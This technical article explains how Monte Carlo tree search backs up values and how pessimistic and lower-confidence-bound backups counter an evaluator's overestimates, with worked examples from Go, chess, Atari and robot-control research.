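# Pessimistic and lower-confidence-bound backups in Monte Carlo tree search

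## How Monte Carlo tree search works and where its evaluator can mislead it

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses a move in a game, or a step in a planning problem, by growing a tree of possible continuations and keeping statistics on how each one turns out. Rémi Coulom presented it in 2006 as a way to play Go, and in the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the selection rule that became standard. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes how MCTS raised Go programs from 14 kyu, the level of an average amateur, to 5 dan, which is advanced but below professional. Programmers have since applied MCTS to most board games and to scheduling, vehicle routing and chemical synthesis. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors also use MCTS.

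Most games are far too large to search to the end, so the program has to estimate the value of positions whose outcome it has not worked out. It does this with an evaluator, which may be a random playout, a neural network or some other scoring model. The backup then combines the estimates at the bottom of the tree into values for the moves at the top. The standard backup averages them, while a pessimistic backup passes up a lower value where the evaluation looks uncertain or risky. Some pessimistic versions subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty, which gives a lower confidence bound; others use a low quantile of the results or the mean of the worst fraction of them (conditional value at risk, CVaR). This is meant to keep the search away from lines whose scores are unreliable. Whether it does depends on what the uncertainty estimate measures and whether that estimate is large where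 the score is badly wrong.

### The search loop

In the tree, nodes stand for positions and edges for moves, and the current position is the root. The program repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, it picks a move at each node until it reaches the edge of the stored tree.
2. Expansion: it adds one or more new positions there.
3. Evaluation: the evaluator scores the new position.
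4. Backup: the program carries the score back up the path to the root and updates the visit count and value of everything it passed.

*A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) calls the third step simulation and the fourth backpropagation, and both names are common. The loop can stop after any iteration and still give an answer, which is useful when time is limited.

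Selection has to divide visits between moves that look good and moves the search has barely tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári borrowed a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses again and again among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + 2C · √(2 ln N / N(a))

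where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the parent node and C is a constant. For results between 0 and 1, C = 1/√2 has a theoretical justification. Suppose a node has 100 visits, 90 of them to a move averaging 0.60 and 10 to a move averaging 0.45. The bonuses come to about 0.45 and 1.36, so the next visit goes to the move with the worse average. A move with no visits gets an infinite bonus, and so every move receives at least one look.

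AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and most programs modelled on it use a variant called PUCT, in which a neural network's guess about good moves steers the exploration. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the AlphaZero design, give the formula in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* as

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the prior, the probability that the network assigns to the move before any search. A move with a tiny prior gets a tiny bonus and may go unvisited for a long time. The rule also needs a substitute for Q when a move has no visits. AlphaZero uses 0, which is a draw on its scale from −1 to 1. Lc0 subtracts an amount from the parent's value, on the assumption that untried moves are probably worse. UCT and PUCT use only averages, visit counts and priors, so neither accounts for how reliable the evaluator is in a particular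 position.

The mean backup is the simplest part. A move's value is the average of all the evaluations made below it:

Q(a) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n, with n = N(a)

The program keeps a running average of each move's results. If a move has nine visits averaging 0.60 and the tenth returns 0.30, the new average is (9 × 0.60 + 0.30) / 10 = 0.57. In a two-player game, the program converts the score to the other player's perspective at every level of the tree, since a win probability of 0.70 for one player is 0.30 for the other.

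Averaging works in chess and Go, even though a single good reply can ruin a move, because selection keeps shifting visits toward that reply. Suppose the first 100 visits below a move return an average of 0.70, and then the search finds a refutation worth 0.10 and concentrates on it. After 100 visits to the refutation, the average has dropped to 0.40, and after 900 it is 0.16. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulated games grows, but in a finite search the average lags behind the move's true value. Browne and colleagues cite a finding that UCT does poorly in games with many trap states, which are positions that lose within a few moves. Traps are common in chess and less so in Go, and the slow change in averages is one likely reason UCT handles them poorly.

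When time runs out, the program can play the move with the highest average or the one with the most visits. These are usually the same move. The Go program Erica kept searching when they differed, and its win rate against GNU Go rose from 47% to 55%. Many programs, including Lc0, play the most-visited move. This guards against choosing a move whose high average comes from only a few evaluations. A less common option is to play the "secure child", the move with the highest lower confidence bound.

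### From random playouts to value networks

Early MCTS programs evaluated a position by playing the game out from it with random or nearly random moves and recording who won. This requires no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. A single playout is weak evidence of a position's value, but each one ends in a real result, and repeated playouts from the same position can end differently, so averaging many of them gives a better estimate.

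The first AlphaGo combined playouts with a value network, a neural network trained to predict the winner from the board position. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the playouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its single network, which takes the board and returns both move priors and an estimate of the probability that the player to move will win. The search calls the network once per new position and averages the win estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extends the design to chess and shogi as AlphaZero, which predicts an expected outcome instead of a win probability because chess has draws. Both programs learn from self-play games, and training reduces (z − v)², the squared difference between the actual result z and the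 network's prediction v.

With a neural network as its evaluator, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then the champion engine, and lost none of their 100 games. But the network changed the kind of error the search has to handle. If a network overrates a position, evaluating that position again returns the same inflated value. AlphaGo Zero reduced this problem a little by rotating or reflecting the board at random before each evaluation, so that the network's biases partly averaged out. AlphaZero dropped this step because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetry.

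Search corrects many of the evaluator's errors. AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated most probable, with no lookahead; with search, the program reached 5,185. If the value network overestimates a position but is right about the positions two moves later, a few dozen visits will bring the average down. Search can't correct the error if the network makes the same mistake about every position the search can reach in the time available.

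*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that replaces the rules of the game inside the tree with a learned model. AlphaZero's search uses the true result when it reaches the end of a game, but MuZero's search uses the network's prediction even there. This did not visibly hurt MuZero in Go, where it kept improving with thinking times up to a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari video games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

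*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the search uses a learned model, the values in the tree converge to what would be optimal if the model were correct. Where the model is inaccurate, the search can settle on arbitrarily bad actions. The convergence proof for UCT does not rule this out, because it assumes that the search samples the real game.

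### Optimism in selection, pessimism in backup

The upper confidence bound in UCT and the lower confidence bounds in pessimistic backups serve different purposes, so they don't conflict. UCT's selection bonus decides where the next visit goes, favoring moves that have had few visits. The program recomputes the bonus each time it passes through the node, and never stores it in Q or passes it to the parent. If the bonus was too optimistic, the search wastes one visit, and that visit shrinks the bonus.

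A pessimistic backup changes the value itself by passing the parent the estimate minus k times its uncertainty, where k is a number the designer sets. This lower value can change which move the program finally plays. An undeserved penalty is not corrected automatically. It makes the move look worse than it is, so the search visits the move less often and may never correct its value.

A search can combine pessimism with exploration by replacing Q with lowered values and keeping the usual exploration bonus. Oren and colleagues' selection rule can express either one, because it adds β times the evaluator's estimated uncertainty to a move's value. A positive β directs the search toward unfamiliar positions, which is useful while a program is still learning. Oren and colleagues suggest a negative β to curb overestimates, but their experiments test only a positive β, so good results there are no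 evidence that a negative one works.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" in this literature refers to at least three things, and a penalty aimed at one of them can miss the others completely.

Sampling error comes from having made few visits. If random playouts from a Go position win 60% of the time, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.15 after 10 playouts and about 0.015 after 1,000. More searching shrinks the error in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The UCT bonus tracks this error, since the size of the bonus comes from a confidence interval for an average of random results.

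Epistemic uncertainty arises when the evaluator's training data did not cover positions like the one it is evaluating. For example, a chess network trained on self-play will almost never have seen a board with five knights on one side. It still returns a value for that board, say 0.70, but the value is an extrapolation. A thousand visits to similar five-knight positions yield a thousand extrapolations from the same network, and their average can be very stable and very wrong. Extra visits help only if they reach positions the network evaluates reliably, or the end of the game. Standard MCTS does not track this uncertainty. Oren and colleagues trace the omission to the method's origins, since its inventors designed it for a known simulator and without a learned value function. Opponents have deliberately steered strong Go programs into positions that their training covered poorly.

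Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the game itself. Chess and Go have none. In backgammon, a player with a captured piece that can re-enter the board only on a six has 11 chances in 36 of rolling one. A perfect evaluator with unlimited time would calculate that probability exactly but still could not predict the roll. If the player wants to win as often as possible, the correct value is a plain average over the rolls, with no penalty for the uncertainty. Giving bad outcomes extra weight may be justified for other aims, such as keeping a robot from falling off a cliff.

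These sources of uncertainty are hard to tell apart from inside a search. The spread of values returned below a node combines the effects of dice rolls, playout noise, real differences between lines, and inconsistencies in the evaluator. Some outputs can also be mistaken for uncertainty estimates. For example, Lc0's network returns separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. An even split between winning and losing means that the network predicts a sharp game, but it doesn't indicate whether that prediction is reliable.

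### Two moves, one of them overrated

Suppose a program must choose between moves A and B, and its evaluator estimates the probability of winning after each. It scores A at 0.55 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and B at 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20. A's score is about right, but B's true value is 0.30. Suppose also that searching deeper doesn't correct the error, because the evaluator scores every position the search can reach below B at about 0.70.

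A mean backup picks B because it compares 0.70 with 0.55 and does not use the other two numbers. Choosing by visit count would also pick B, because with equal priors, MuZero's constants and 800 simulations, PUCT would give B roughly 700 visits and A roughly 100. This mistake lowers the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

Now subtract k times the uncertainty from each score:

| k | A: 0.55 − 0.05k | B: 0.70 − 0.20k | Choice |
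|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean backup) | 0.55 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.60 | B |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.40 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |

B loses value four times as fast as A, and the order flips at k = 1. In general, where B has both the higher score and the higher uncertainty, A wins once

k > (score of B − score of A) / (uncertainty of B − uncertainty of A)

which here is (0.70 − 0.55) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.

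The formula does not use B's true value, so if B had really been worth 0.70, any k above 1 would still have rejected the better move. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select an overestimated one (maximisation bias). That is a reason to expect the first case more often than one might think, but it is only a tendency and does not determine what k should be.

The formula is also very sensitive to the evaluator's uncertainty estimate for B. If that estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the threshold rises from 1 to 3. If it falls to 0.05, the same as for A, the denominator is zero. Both moves then receive the same penalty, so the search plays B at every k.

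## Why searching more can favour overestimated positions

A search looks for high scores, and a high score is more likely than others to contain an error in its favour. Suppose ten moves are each worth exactly 0.50, and the evaluator's score for each one misses by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation σ of 0.10. Each score taken alone is right on average, yet the highest of the ten averages 0.65. This is maximisation bias, and it grows with the number of scores the search compares. For independent, normally distributed errors and positions of equal value, the highest score is too high by the following amounts on average:

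| Positions compared | Expected excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

For large n the excess grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), so it rises slowly but never stops.

Inflation does no harm if it affects every move equally, because the ranking stays the same. It can do harm when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose move A has a true winning probability of 0.55 and an exact score, while nine other moves have true winning probabilities of 0.50 and scores with errors of σ = 0.10. The highest of the nine scores averages about 0.65, and at least one exceeds A's score about 96% of the time. The program then chooses a move whose winning probability is five percentage points lower, even though its evaluator is unbiased.

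A network that overrates one position usually overrates similar ones too, so the errors in a thousand related positions behave like far fewer independent draws. An error shared by every position doesn't change the choice of move, but an error confined to one branch, like the one behind move B in the earlier example, still can. In two-player games, the opponent's turns have the opposite effect, because there the search looks for the replies that score best for the opponent. This offsets some of the inflation, though the two effects don't necessarily cancel in a given position.

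### Mean, maximum and power-mean backups

The backup determines how much of the inflation reaches the root. A maximum backup gives a node the value of its best-scoring child, so it passes up that child's whole error. A mean backup dilutes the error by averaging that child with all the others, but it is also biased because it includes visits to bad moves that the player would never choose.

Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured both biases in Crazy Stone, his program for Go on a 9×9 board. He took 1,500 positions from self-play, searched each one with random playouts, and compared each backup's value with the one the program reached after twice as many simulations. The errors are in points of the final Go score:

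| Simulations | Mean backup: average error | Maximum backup: average error | Mean backup: root-mean-square error | Maximum backup: root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | 6.44 | 41.70 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | 6.26 | 9.48 |
| 16,384 | −0.57 | +0.01 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | 1.85 | 1.49 |

With few simulations, the move with the best average is often just the luckiest one, so backing up the maximum greatly overestimates the position's value. The maximum becomes more accurate than the mean only at about 65,000 simulations. Crazy Stone used a blend that shifted from the mean towards the value of the best move as visits accumulated, and this blend was at least as accurate as both the mean and the maximum at every search length. However, Coulom's reference value came from the same kind of playouts, so the table shows only sampling error, not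 any systematic error the playouts make on a type of position.

Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, replace the blend with a single formula. Their algorithm, Power-UCT, keeps UCT's selection rule and gives a node the power mean of its moves' values:

V = ( Σ (N(a)/N) · Q(a)^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1, V is the ordinary average. As p grows, high values count for more and V approaches the maximum. A p below 1 would make the backup pessimistic, and V would approach the minimum as p goes to −∞, but Power-UCT only uses p of 1 or more.

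To see what each backup does with an overrated move, take a node with two moves, both worth 0.50. The evaluator scores one of them correctly and gives 0.90 to every position below the other. The node's value then depends on how the search has divided its visits:

| Share of visits to the overrated move | Mean (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
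| 10% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

In the top row, averaging almost removes the error, because the single bad score leads to extra visits that return 0.50 and bring the mean back down.

When the whole branch is overrated, extra visits return 0.90 again, so selection gives the overrated move a growing share of visits. With these two moves and the UCT formula at its standard constant, that move gets about 77% of the first 100 visits, 92% of 1,000 and 98% of 10,000, and the node's mean rises from 0.81 to 0.87 to 0.89. Concentrating visits on the highest-scoring move makes the average converge to that move's estimated value, whether the move is the best or only the most overrated.

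A backup nearer the maximum can still be the better choice. Dam and colleagues tested Power-UCT on FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice where a step goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. With 262,144 simulations per move, UCT reached the goal in 69% of runs, Power-UCT with p = 2.2 in 81%, and the maximum in 69%. In PocMan, a Pac-Man maze in which the agent sees only its surroundings, 65,536 simulations earned 32 points with the mean, 53 with p = 10 and only 15 with the maximum. These results come from tuned values of p and searches that use rollouts, so they don't show how Power-UCT handles a neural network that repeats its mistakes. In *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022) argue that even programs as strong as AlphaGo and AlphaZero need so many simulations partly because averaging underestimates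 values.

### Adding search to trained Atari agents

The clearest early demonstration that a search can seek out a learned evaluator's errors comes from Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. They took publicly available agents trained on 50 million frames of Atari games with Rainbow, an algorithm that learns an estimate Q of the future reward from each action. A Rainbow agent normally looks at the current screen and takes the action with the highest Q. Hallak and colleagues added lookahead without any further training. From each state they simulated every possible sequence of actions to a fixed depth d, added up the rewards along the way, and used Q only at the end:

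Q_d(s, a) = max [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1) r_(d−1) + γ^d Q(s_d, a_d) ]

The maximum runs over all sequences that begin with action a, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q_d.

Unlike MCTS, this exhaustive, breadth-first search expands everything to the same depth, keeps no visit counts and backs up the maximum value. It therefore lacks the averaging that dilutes an isolated error in MCTS. Its drop in performance is evidence about the effect of maximising over a learned value function, and applies to MCTS only to the extent that visits have concentrated on a few actions.

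The simulator was an exact copy of the game, so the lookahead gave the agent correct information about the next few steps and their rewards. Scores still fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was worst at depth 1. The agent and its own one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Search hurt performance most in Frostbite, which has 18 actions, the most of any game tested.

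In one Breakout frame, the ball is dropping and the paddle has to go left. The agent's Q-values for the current frame correctly favour "left", but after one simulated step, the state reached by going left gets the lowest value, so the search goes right. During training, the agent had almost always gone left in such situations. It had therefore rarely seen what follows the other actions, and its value estimates for the resulting states were inaccurate and happened to be high.

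Hallak and colleagues also measured the Bellman error, the gap between the agent's estimate for an action and its revised estimate one simulated step later. Averaged over 200 episodes, the error for actions the agent did not prefer was 1.5 times the error for its preferred action in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. The evaluator was therefore less consistent on the alternatives that the search explored.

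### Deriving the correction

Their remedy, Bellman-corrected tree search (BCTS), calculates how much extra inflation the unfamiliar actions receive and subtracts it. The calculation rests on two assumptions:

- The estimate at each leaf is normally distributed around the true value. Its standard deviation is σ_o if the sequence starts with the action the trained agent would have taken, and a larger σ_e if it starts with any other.
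- Within each of these two groups, every sequence collects the same reward and ends in a state with the same true value. Nothing but noise separates the leaves in a group.

Hallak and colleagues describe the second assumption as a worst case, since real rewards would help the search somewhat. The derivation also treats the errors at different leaves as independent.

With A actions and depth d, A^(d−1) leaves follow the trained agent's action and A^d − A^(d−1) follow the others (64 and 192 for four actions and depth 4). The search takes the highest-valued leaf in each group, which overestimates the value on average by B_o in the first group and B_e in the second. B_e is larger because the second group's leaves are noisier and, with more than two actions, more numerous. BCTS keeps the value of the trained agent's action unchanged and subtracts γ^d (B_e − B_o) from the value of every other action.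 If the assumptions hold, the trained agent's action then has the higher value on average exactly when it is better.

For larger trees the gap has a simple approximation:

B_e − B_o ≈ √(2 ln A) · (σ_e√d − σ_o√(d−1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2

Put in A = 4, d = 4, σ_o = 1 and σ_e = 2. The first factor is √(2 ln 4) ≈ 1.665, the bracket is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1.732 = 2.268, and the last term is 0.5:

1.665 × 2.268 − 0.5 ≈ 3.28

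An uncorrected search would on average favour an unfamiliar action that was up to 3.28 points worse before discounting, or 3.15 with γ = 0.99. The unapproximated formulas give excesses of about 2.4 and 5.5, a gap of 3.1. If both groups had σ = 1, the approximate gap would be 0.45, so most of the gap in this example comes from the difference in noise rather than the larger number of leaves.

With these numbers, the bias gap is larger at depth 4, so it doesn't explain why depth 1 did the most damage. Hallak and colleagues point to two things that improve with depth. The best of many leaves varies less from case to case than the best of a few, and real rewards make up more of the total as discounting shrinks the estimate's share.

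σ_o and σ_e are unknown, so BCTS estimates them from the Bellman error. It treats the values of an action before and after one simulated step as two samples of the same quantity. If the values are 10 and 12, the error δ is 2, and the estimated standard deviation is δ/√2 ≈ 1.41. BCTS uses the error of the trained agent's action for σ_o and the average error of the other actions for σ_e. Hallak and colleagues suggest a separate technique as an improvement, in which the penalties come from uncertainty estimates that the evaluator learns.

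BCTS is simple to run. The search replaces the trained agent's action only if another action scores higher by more than the penalty. This rule could help even where the two assumptions are false, because it favours a well-trained agent's usual choices over alternatives about which the search has little information.

### Scores in the Atari games

BCTS already scored higher than the plain agent at depth 1, and it kept improving up to depth 4, the deepest search tested. At depth 4 it more than doubled the agent's score in several games and reached about five times the original score in BeamRider. It usually beat uncorrected search too, but in Asteroids the two did equally well. These comparisons use median scores over 200 episodes. Hallak and colleagues derived the form of the penalty from theory, but they also multiplied it by a constant that they tuned over a range of values. It's hard to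 say how much of the gain came from the theory and how much from the tuning.

A second experiment changed the training instead of correcting the search. Hallak and colleagues trained agents from scratch with DQN, a simpler predecessor of Rainbow, and let uncorrected tree search pick every action. The evaluator therefore learned from the states that its search visited. Each run had two days on the same hardware:

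| Game | DQN without search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

Searching to depth 4 beat the scores without search, which come from another team's runs, in all five games. It used roughly 1 million frames of experience, compared with 30 million without search. Scores improved less steadily with depth than Hallak and colleagues say, since Breakout and Video Pinball both drop at one point, and depth 1 did worse than no search in two games. Still, uncorrected search mostly helped once the evaluator had trained on the kind of input it would get from the search. The same is true of AlphaZero,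 which trains through self-play. Silver and colleagues found that it kept getting stronger with more thinking time.

### Later evidence from robot control

No direct replication of the Atari experiments seems to have appeared. The closest parallel is in simulated robot control. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) added search to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without it. The search samples sequences of three actions in a learned model, scores the end of each with a value function, and refines the best ones, without building a tree. Adding search lowered the average normalised score from 1.46 to 0.67 on the Gym tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on the DeepMind Control Suite. Search helped on one of the four benchmarks, a set of tasks for humanoids with hands, where the score rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

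Model errors were not the main cause. TD-MPC2, an agent with a similar design and comparable model errors, gained from the same search procedure on most Control Suite tasks. The change was in MR.Q's value function, which began to overestimate returns in nearly every environment. Training with search therefore does not solve the problem if the value function learns to evaluate a different policy. Here too, search chose the actions during training, but the value function was learning to evaluate a network that acts without search.

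Chang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by training ten value functions and using the lowest of their estimates, along with a few smaller changes. The scores rose to 1.54 on Gym and 0.81 on the Control Suite, the latter still slightly below the agent without search. One ablation isolated the effect of pessimism in the search by keeping the minimum in training but using the average of the ten estimates in the search. The Gym score dropped by 0.33 and the Control Suite score by 0.02. Using the minimum in the search as well as in training therefore improved the scores, but by a large amount only on some tasks.

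Search can fail even with a perfect evaluator, so a score that falls with more search does not prove overestimation. Chang and colleagues give the example of a chain in which one action out of ten leads forward and any other ends the run. A thousand random sequences have a 63% chance of containing the right one at length 3, and about one chance in ten million at length 10. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that UCT made worse decisions with larger trees than with small ones in artificial two-player games where every wrong move loses. They proved that this can happen even when the search is given the true value of every position. If the search explores too evenly, the proportions of won positions below a good and a bad move become almost equal deep in the tree, and the moves can no longer be distinguished by their averages.

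The proof needs an enormous exploration constant, but in experiments with imperfect evaluators the effect appeared at much lower values. The effect almost disappeared in games where only half of the alternatives to the right move were losing. Researchers had found the same paradox in minimax search in the 1980s. A pessimistic backup aimed at uncertain evaluations has nothing to correct in these cases. But averaging can't explain the Atari results, because that search did not average. The Bellman errors and the success of the correction both suggest that the evaluator was the cause.

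### Bias that the correction leaves in place

BCTS removes the inflation that comes from choosing among noisy estimates, but not systematic error, which would remain even if the noise were zero. If the evaluator in the example with four actions and depth 4 also overrates every state behind the unfamiliar actions by 2 points, subtracting 3.28 cancels the effect of the noise, but those actions still look 2 points too good. The Bellman error is a poor indicator of this bias, because estimates that are 2 points too high both before and after the simulated step nearly agree.

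Hallak and colleagues justify assuming unbiased errors by noting that training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. That is a reason to expect errors to balance out over the states the agent trained on, but a much weaker one for states it rarely saw. They explain the Breakout frame by saying that the network pulled its estimates for rarely seen states up towards a higher average, which would be a systematic overestimate. The tuned multiplier may have partly compensated for this in practice. A larger penalty makes the search less likely to choose systematically overrated actions, but also less likely to choose actions that are better than the trained agent's choice.

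## Confidence bounds computed from visits, and what they leave out

BCTS estimated the noise in its evaluator from the Bellman error. A search can also estimate noise from the number of scores it has collected for a move and how much they vary. This gives an interval around the average score, and the lower end can serve as a pessimistic value.

### Passing intervals up the tree

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) gives a version of this idea and proves that it finds a good move. The paper simplifies MCTS by fixing the tree in advance and sampling only its leaves. Each sample is a random number between 0 and 1, such as the result of a playout. Samples from the same leaf are independent, and their long-run average is the leaf's true value.

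The aim is to find the best move at the root with as few samples as possible. When the tree is only one level deep, this is best-arm identification, a bandit problem in which a gambler wants to find out which slot machine pays best and doesn't mind losing money along the way. UCT grew out of a different bandit problem, in which the gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing.

After N samples with an average of m, the interval for a leaf is

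m ± √(β / 2N), with β = ln(n/δ) + 3 ln ln(n/δ) + 1.5 ln(1 + ln N)

Here n is the number of leaves and δ is the probability of error that the user will accept. β hardly changes as samples accumulate, so the interval shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√N.

The search then passes both ends of the interval up the tree:

- Where the player moves, the node takes the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound among its children.
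- Where the opponent moves, the node takes the lowest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

If every leaf's true value lies inside its interval, then the true value of every node above also lies inside that node's interval. The intervals are as narrow as that assumption alone allows.

Suppose the player chooses between moves C and D, the opponent has two replies to each, and δ is 0.1. The search has divided its samples unevenly:

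| Leaf | Samples | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, first reply | 400 | 0.60 | 0.485 to 0.715 |
| C, second reply | 100 | 0.75 | 0.524 to 0.976 |
| D, first reply | 400 | 0.35 | 0.235 to 0.465 |
| D, second reply | 25 | 0.90 | 0.458 to 1 |

The opponent moves after C, so C's lower bound is the smaller of 0.485 and 0.524, and its upper bound is the smaller of 0.715 and 0.976. This gives C an interval of 0.485 to 0.715. The same calculation gives D an interval of 0.235 to 0.465. The player moves at the root, so the root takes the larger of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds, which gives it an interval of 0.485 to 0.715.

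C is worth at least 0.485 and D at most 0.465, so C is better if the intervals hold. The interval for D's second reply is still more than half the scale wide, but the search doesn't need to narrow it, because the first reply already limits D to 0.465.

### When to stop, and what the search can promise

Kaufmann and Koolen test two variants, UGapE-MCTS and LUCB-MCTS, which differ mainly in how they pick the leading move. At each step, the search compares the leader with a challenger, which is the move with the highest upper bound among the rest. It descends the tree from whichever of the two has the wider confidence interval, following the highest upper bound at the player's nodes and the lowest lower bound at the opponent's. It then samples the leaf it reaches and updates the intervals above it.

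The search stops when

upper bound of challenger − lower bound of leader < ε

where ε is the loss in value that the user will tolerate. With 100 samples at every leaf in the example, C's interval would have been 0.374 to 0.826 and D's 0.124 to 0.576. The difference would have been 0.576 − 0.374 = 0.202, so the search would have continued. With the samples in the table it is 0.465 − 0.485 = −0.02, so the search stops even with ε = 0.

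The chosen move is guaranteed to be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof first shows that, with at least this probability, every leaf's interval contains its true value at all times. When this holds, the leader is worth at least its lower bound and no other move is worth more than the challenger's upper bound, so the stopping rule limits the possible loss to ε.

The formula for β also deals with maximisation bias. A win-or-loss result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of N results has a standard deviation σ of at most 0.5/√N. The highest of n such averages is too high by roughly σ√(2 ln n), which is at most √(ln n / 2N). The ln n inside β widens every interval enough to cover this bias. Going from 4 leaves to 1,000 only widens an interval based on 400 samples from ±0.115 to ±0.153.

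In tests on artificial trees, the method needed far fewer samples than its predecessor, FindTopWinner, which samples the surviving leaves evenly and eliminates bad ones in rounds. Kaufmann and Koolen generated 10,000 trees with 1,000 leaves each and allowed an error rate of 10%. The method's two variants used about 142,000 and 143,000 samples per tree, compared with 2.25 million for FindTopWinner, and none of the three made an error. On a smaller tree with 27 leaves, the two variants used about 1,600 samples and chose wrongly less than 1% of the time. Error rates this far below the permitted level suggest that the intervals are wider than they need to be.

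### The assumption of unbiased leaves

The guarantee depends on each leaf's samples averaging to its true value. Random playouts generally don't meet this condition in a real game, because they measure how often a player wins from a position under random play. A value network doesn't meet it either, because evaluating a position again only repeats the network's error.

AlphaZero evaluates each position once, and with one sample per leaf the formula gives a half-width of at least 1.95 in the four-leaf example, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a usable interval, such a program has to pool the scores of many different positions below a move. UCT does the same, and Kaufmann and Koolen call its intervals heuristic for that reason. The proportions of good and bad replies in the pool change during the search, so the interval isn't guaranteed to contain the move's value even if the evaluator is unbiased.

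### Choosing the final move by its lower bound

Some Go programs use a pooled interval of this kind at the very end of the search, to play the "secure child" instead of the most-visited move. In its simplest form, this rule plays the move with the highest value of

Q(a) − k · s / √N(a)

where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, and s/√N(a) is the standard error of their average. With s = 0.3 and k = 5, three moves might look like this:

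| Move | Visits | Average | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 0.58 | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| Y | 150 | 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.58 |
| Z | 4 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.05 |

Z has the highest average, but it is based on only four scores. X has the most visits, perhaps because the search found Y's best continuation too late for Y's visit count to catch up. The lower bound selects Y. With much more time, Y would also have the most visits, so choosing by visits would select the same move.

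KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses lower bounds by default to choose which move to play. Its example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, sets the required margin at five standard deviations and applies the rule only to moves with at least 15% as many visits as the top move. Y would qualify with about 19%. Separate settings weight evaluations by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, which is a different kind of information from a visit count. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, adopted lower bounds in version 0.17. The release notes list the change as an improvement in move choice at the root but give no figure for the gain in playing strength.

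This rule leaves the values inside the tree as ordinary averages, so it isn't a pessimistic backup. It protects the program from playing a move because of a few lucky scores, but it can't correct an error that has already spread through hundreds of evaluations.

### Passing up a mean and a standard deviation

Wasserstein Monte Carlo tree search (W-MCTS) carries uncertainty through the whole tree without turning it into a bound. Each node stores the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution instead of a single value. Dam, Stenger and colleagues designed the method for problems with a lot of randomness or hidden information (*Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport*, 2023). A separate method for robust planning has the same name.

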